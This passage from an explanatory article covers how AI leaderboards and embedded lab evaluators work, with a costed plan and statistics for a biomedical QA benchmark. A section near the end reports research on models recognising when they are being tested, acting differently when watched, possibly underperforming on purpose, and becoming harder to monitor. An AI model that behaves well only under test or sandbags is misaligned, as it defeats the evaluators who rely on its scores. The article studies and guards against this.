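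Rules also need penalties. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to get around the limit on submissions. They barred the team for a year, which they could do easily because Baidu was not their customer.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Leaderboards mostly test models that companies choose to make available. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, where they can also examine internal systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

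OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison describes their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to report a harsh finding even if nobody can veto it.

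In a BioCreative track, the organisers control the test, the scores and the publication, and the teams can at most withdraw. An embedded evaluator controls its own conclusions, but the company decides what it can see and has a say over part of what it publishes. The evaluator can learn things that no public test would reveal, such as how a company uses a model before release, but it can't easily produce a ranking because each company agrees to its own terms. METR works inside both companies, so it could run some of the same tests in each and publish the comparison if the agreements allow it.

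Readers can judge an evaluation report better if the evaluator states who paid for the work, what it asked to see and did not get, and how many passages the company removed. The evaluator should also say whether any of those passages would have changed its conclusions.

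## Planning a language-model leaderboard: a worked example

Suppose a national association of medical librarians wants to run a leaderboard of AI systems that answer biomedical questions. Its members look up answers for doctors and nurses, and many have to decide which system, if any, their hospital should pay for. The association sells no AI product and can recruit people who know the work.

The table shows its plan for the first year. The prices are assumptions that a real operator would replace: $80 for an hour of expert time, 10 cents for an answer from a language model on its own, and $1 for an answer from a system that searches the literature first.

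| Decision | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| User | Librarians choosing a system; 12 of them time their work with three systems and with their current search tool | 200 hours, $16,000 |
| Source of questions | 1,200 real requests from clinicians, each with its answer in a different recent paper | 900 hours, $72,000 |
| Answers | A second expert answers each question separately, with a target of 90% agreement; a third settles disputes | 460 hours, $37,000 |
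| Score | Share of right answers, decided by a synonym list and then by model judges | 100 hours of checking, $8,000 |
| Hidden set | 1,000 private questions; another 100 are public, for practice | Included above |
| Submission budget | Two systems per developer at a time; 40 full tests a year, half of them retests | $39,000 in model fees |
| Ties | A range of ranks for each system, from comparisons on the same questions | A few hours of computing |
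| Renewal | New questions every year; ten systems take both the old and the new test | $8,000 in model fees |
| Disclosure | Funders, prompts, versions, dates, prices and number of attempts | Staff time; some companies may object |
| Appeals | Scores are provisional for two weeks; three outsiders decide disputes | 50 hours, $4,000 |

The total is $184,000, of which $109,000 is for the questions and answers. The association also needs at least one engineer, whose salary is not included in the total.

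### Users, questions and answers

The association collects requests that clinicians have sent to its members and removes anything that could identify a patient. It keeps those with a short answer in a paper from the past six months that it may legally reuse. Many models will have finished training before those papers appeared, which reduces contamination. But the scores will be a poor guide to how systems handle long-established facts, such as standard drug doses. A plain title like "Short answers from recent biomedical papers" would make this limit clear.

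Each question comes from a different paper because questions about the same text tend to be easy or hard together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34, which made the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

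Before the full set is written, two experts separately answer 100 pilot questions. If they agree on 90, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The pilot can therefore reveal bad instructions, but it is too small to measure their quality precisely.

The association also needs a rule for disagreements between annotators. Annotators in TREC's PLABA track, which covers plain-language versions of medical abstracts, agreed with an F-measure of only 0.52 when identifying difficult terms and 0.46 when classifying how to replace them. Ondov and colleagues found that many disagreements were about exactly where a term began and ended, or which of several valid kinds of replacement to choose. They therefore changed the scoring to accept a 75% overlap with the marked term and more than one kind of replacement.

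The association does something similar when its experts differ only in wording or detail. If they differ on the facts, a third expert either chooses the answer or drops the question. Dropping disputed questions makes the test tidier than a librarian's real work, so the association publishes how many it dropped.

An answer counts as right if it matches the key or a listed synonym. Two models from different developers judge the rest, and experts check 50 of their verdicts in each test. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a model judge at least five times for every published score, because the judge's verdicts can vary even when the operator fixes the version and sets randomness to zero. The developers of *Jais 3*, by contrast, assumed that judges with no deliberate randomness added no variation. The association follows the more cautious advice because the judges see only answers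 that are not on the list, so repeating the judging adds little work.

The table shows refusals separately from wrong answers, although neither earns a point. This is because a librarian can look elsewhere after a refusal but may pass a confident mistake on to a doctor.

### How many questions?

Suppose a system gets 87% of 1,000 questions right. Its standard error is the square root of the share right times the share wrong, divided by the number of questions:

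√(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 0.0106, or about 1.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the system's true score is plausibly anywhere from about 85% to 89%.

Comparing two systems takes a different calculation, because only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard test for this, McNemar's test. Suppose there are 100 such questions out of 1,000, and system A is right on 55 of them and system B on 45. A leads by one point, but a fair coin tossed 100 times often lands 55–45, so the lead could easily be luck. A would need to win about 60 to 40, a lead of two points, to make luck an unlikely explanation.

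The number of questions at which a given lead becomes statistically significant is roughly:

questions = share of questions on which the systems disagree × (1.96 / lead)²

The lead is squared, so detecting half the lead takes four times as many questions.

Two systems that are each right 87% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will disagree on 22.6% of questions (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). To detect a one-point difference between them, the association would need 0.226 × (1.96 / 0.01)², or about 8,700 questions. But good systems tend to fail on the same hard questions. If they disagree on only 10%, the association would need about 3,800.

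Even these numbers are too low for reliable planning. If A's true lead is one point, its measured lead will be below one point about half the time, and a test of this size will then miss the difference. Miller's sample-size formula allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

| True lead | Unrelated mistakes: 50% chance | Unrelated mistakes: 80% chance | 10% disagreement: 50% chance | 10% disagreement: 80% chance |
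|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,700 | 17,800 | 3,800 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 4,400 | 960 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 970 | 2,000 | 420 | 860 |

At $109 per scored question, 7,800 questions would cost about $850,000 a year. Few librarians would choose a system because it is right on one more question in a hundred, so the association settles for 1,000 questions and accepts that it can't tell apart systems with close scores.

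The formulas may also underestimate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, the correct interval is twice as wide as the published one, and narrowing it to that width would take four times as many questions.

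### Repeated runs and ties

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, reports five repeats of 28 tasks for each of ten models. The result changed between pass and fail at least once in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, but the average scores had a typical standard deviation of only 1.3 points. The Jais 3 developers ran each of their models three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a test with only 100 questions.

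The association runs every system three times. Suppose each system answers a third of the questions correctly in 90% of runs and answers the rest the same way every time. If two such systems disagree on 10% of questions in a single run, six of those ten percentage points come from chance variation between runs (twice 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.1). Averaging three runs cuts the six points to two. With 1,000 questions, the smallest lead that the test has an 80% chance of detecting then falls from 2.8 points to 2.2.

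*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for the best number of runs:

runs = √((variation between runs × cost of a question) / (variation between questions × cost of an answer))

In this example, the variation is 0.03 between runs and 0.083 between questions. A question costs $109 but is used in 40 tests, so it costs about $2.70 per test. If an answer costs 10 cents, the formula gives three runs. At $1 an answer, the formula gives one, but the association still pays for three because a single run isn't enough to measure how much a system varies between runs.

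In the same paper, 16 models each attempted 99 programming problems five times, and the test was too small to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

Some evaluators reduce the variation by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next word. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests using such settings to minimise randomness. Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model answers two-thirds of true-or-false questions correctly. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to 75% although the model is otherwise unchanged. The association keeps the setting that each developer recommends, since librarians will probably use it too.

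Displaying ties also requires accounting for the number of comparisons. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so the association applies a threshold 190 times stricter to each comparison. This raises the lead needed to count as a real difference from about 1.5 to 2.8 points. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can calculate such comparisons from a table of answers.

The association states these limits before anyone submits. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two African languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, is a good model. It describes a test with 180 hidden sentences and says that a gap of less than about three points on the main score often means nothing. It also proposes publishing scores for individual grammatical features without ranking them, because each rests on about nine sentences. In the librarians' test, a topic with 100 questions would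 have an interval of about 6.6 points either way, so the association publishes topic scores without ranks.

### Secrecy, renewal and appeals

The association queries every system itself, so teams never receive the test file. It doesn't add decoy questions, because their main use is to stop people from answering by hand and they would multiply the model fees. The makers of hosted models, which run on a company's own computers, still receive the questions. The association asks them not to keep the questions and replaces the whole set after a year in case they do. Developers see only a total score, rounded to a whole point, and can't withdraw it.

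When the new set is ready, ten systems take both tests, so that readers can tell a harder test from worse systems. The association also keeps most of its question writers from year to year. In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, the best scores for finding documents averaged 0.241 over four batches, down from 0.323 the year before, and the organisers suggest that new experts, who wrote 64% of the questions, may be part of the reason. (The paper's text gives the 2026 figure as 0.142, but that is the average for all systems in its table.)

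Appeals have to work without revealing the test, so during the two provisional weeks a developer can see how many requests failed and why, but not the questions. To find errors in the answer key, the association has an expert review every question where more than half of the systems give the same answer and it differs from the key. BioASQ does something similar after each edition. Before the final results come out, its experts add valid answers and synonyms that systems found. If the key changes, the association rescores every saved answer and gives the test a new version number.

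Once the association retires a test set, it publishes the set with the answer key, and anyone can challenge an answer. The appeals panel has a librarian, a statistician and a biomedical researcher, none of whom works for a company with a model on the leaderboard. The association pays all the model fees, so the leaderboard doesn't depend on developers' money.

### Where the shared-task model stops fitting

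BioCreative's organisers scored files, which stay the same, but a hosted model can change or disappear. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes 18 months of running GPT models on the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials. After one undocumented update in November 2024, a model's typical error changed sharply within a day. Four of the eight model variants in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) went offline a month after the measurements, so nobody can repeat the study. The paper advises evaluators to keep every raw output, date every measurement and present a ranking as a dated document.

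Repeating the runs doesn't solve this problem. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that if a model drifts during sampling, more samples don't necessarily make the average more reliable, because there is no single score to estimate. The association spreads its three runs over three days of one week. If a system varies as much as the one in the example above, its best and worst runs should differ by more than 1.8 points only about one time in 20, so a larger gap is a reason to investigate before publishing.

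Some of the variation comes from how a company runs the model. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on the researchers' own server, using a method that prevents other requests handled at the same time from affecting an answer. All 700 outputs over two days were identical, character for character. The method made the run 18% slower when several requests arrived at once, and a commercial service may not offer it. One of the 14 deployments in the study gave consistent results within a day but different ones the next, so a one-day check would have missed the change.

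Problems caused by an evaluator's settings can also look like faults in the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* withdraws an earlier claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible. These models can reason at length before answering, and the study's time limit may have cut them off. The association therefore sets a long time limit and records the reason for every missing answer.

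#### Prompts, tools and money

A hosted model's score also depends on the prompt. In MedHopQA, Bajaber and Alliheedi gained far more by replacing a plain prompt with an elaborate one than by switching to a newer Gemini model. A table comparing the older model's score with the elaborate prompt to the newer model's score with the plain prompt could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

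The association handles this with two lists. On the first, every model gets the same prompt and no tools. On the second, developers choose their own prompts and tools but can spend at most $1 per question, and the table shows the price next to the score. The systems on the second list are closer to what a hospital would buy. Testing them also uses most of the budget, since ten tests at $3,000 each cost $30,000 of the $39,000 in fees.

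Simple tests are still cheap to run. *GateTruth* (2026), a test of computer-chip design, reports that two further runs of three models on 60 tasks cost $5.63, or less than two cents an answer. But in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that soaring computing costs were squeezing the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. An operator who expects systems to do more work per question should budget for rising fees, even if the price of a simple answer falls.

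#### Entries built on commercial models

Shared tasks now routinely accept such entries. Teams in the 2026 BioASQ question-answering task used GPT, Gemini and Claude models and open models such as Llama and Qwen. The overview gives a single best score per batch across all of them. The PLABA track also accepted GPT and Gemini entries alongside open models. Ondov and colleagues report that only large language models were competitive in its first year, and the organisers added an easier task partly to let smaller teams take part.

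This is reasonable when the aim is to find out what works, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from the team's own work. Two teams' scores may differ mainly because one team could afford a better model. The association's second list therefore shows how much each system improves on its underlying model's score in the first list.

In the 2025 BioGen track at TREC, systems answered biomedical questions with references and could cite only a fixed collection of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts. This makes references comparable across systems, although a commercial model may still use facts it learned elsewhere.

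The track also shows how expert judging becomes the bottleneck. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report 87 runs from 15 teams, each of which could submit up to ten per task. For the answer-writing task, the organisers could have experts judge only 30 runs, including the organisers' own baseline, and the experts finished 17 of them. The association chose short answers with a key mainly because they avoid most of this work, even though librarians also need longer answers.

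#### Systems that nobody describes

Shared-task organisers can ask each team for a paper about its method. A company may decline to say what its model trained on, or whether a request goes to one model or several, and the association can't force it to. If the association left the model out, librarians would have no score for a product they may be considering, so it lists the model and marks the missing details as "unknown". Readers can then use the score to choose a product, but not to learn why the product did well.

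#### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, which the programs that marked gene names in 2006 could not do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

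Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, which does not show whether they behave differently in one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same distinction about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit records, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. cheema objects that the company hardly estimated how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Such changes may also become harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

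The problem is most serious for safety tests, because a model could behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Knowledge of a paper is harder to fake, but a model could still answer more carefully on a test than for a customer, or deliberately do worse on the test. The association therefore sends 200 of its questions both as exam questions and in the clinicians' original words, and compares the scores. With so few questions it would notice only a difference of about 4.4 points or more, but sending all 1,000 in both forms would double the fees.

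### A checklist for judging an existing leaderboard

Few leaderboards will pass every check. One that fails several can still help rule out weak systems, but a claim that one system is the best needs good answers to questions 5 to 9 in particular.

1. Who is the ranking for, and do the questions resemble their work? Be wary if the title promises more than the questions test.
2. Does the table include the tool that users have now? Without it, even the winner may be no improvement.
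3. Who wrote the answers, and how often did two experts agree? Look for a count of errors found since release.
4. How does the operator decide that an answer is right? If a model judges, people should have checked a sample of its verdicts.
5. How many questions are there? Divide 100 by the square root of that number. With 1,000 questions the result is about 3, and a lead of fewer points than that may be luck.
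6. Does the table show ties, and does the operator compare systems on the same questions?
7. How many times did each system run, and on how many days? A single run is weak evidence when scores are close.
8. Could the systems have seen the questions or answers? Check how old the questions are, who has received them and whether the systems could search the web.
9. How many attempts did each developer have, and does the table show all of them?
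10. Who chose the prompt and the tools, and what did each answer cost?
11. Does each score have a date and an exact model version? An old score for a hosted model may describe something that no longer exists.
12. What happens when a system refuses or crashes? Leaving those questions out rewards systems that skip the hard ones.
13. Who owns and pays for the leaderboard, and has any ranked company seen the answers?
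14. What happens when someone finds a mistake? A good operator corrects the key, rescores every system and publishes the change.
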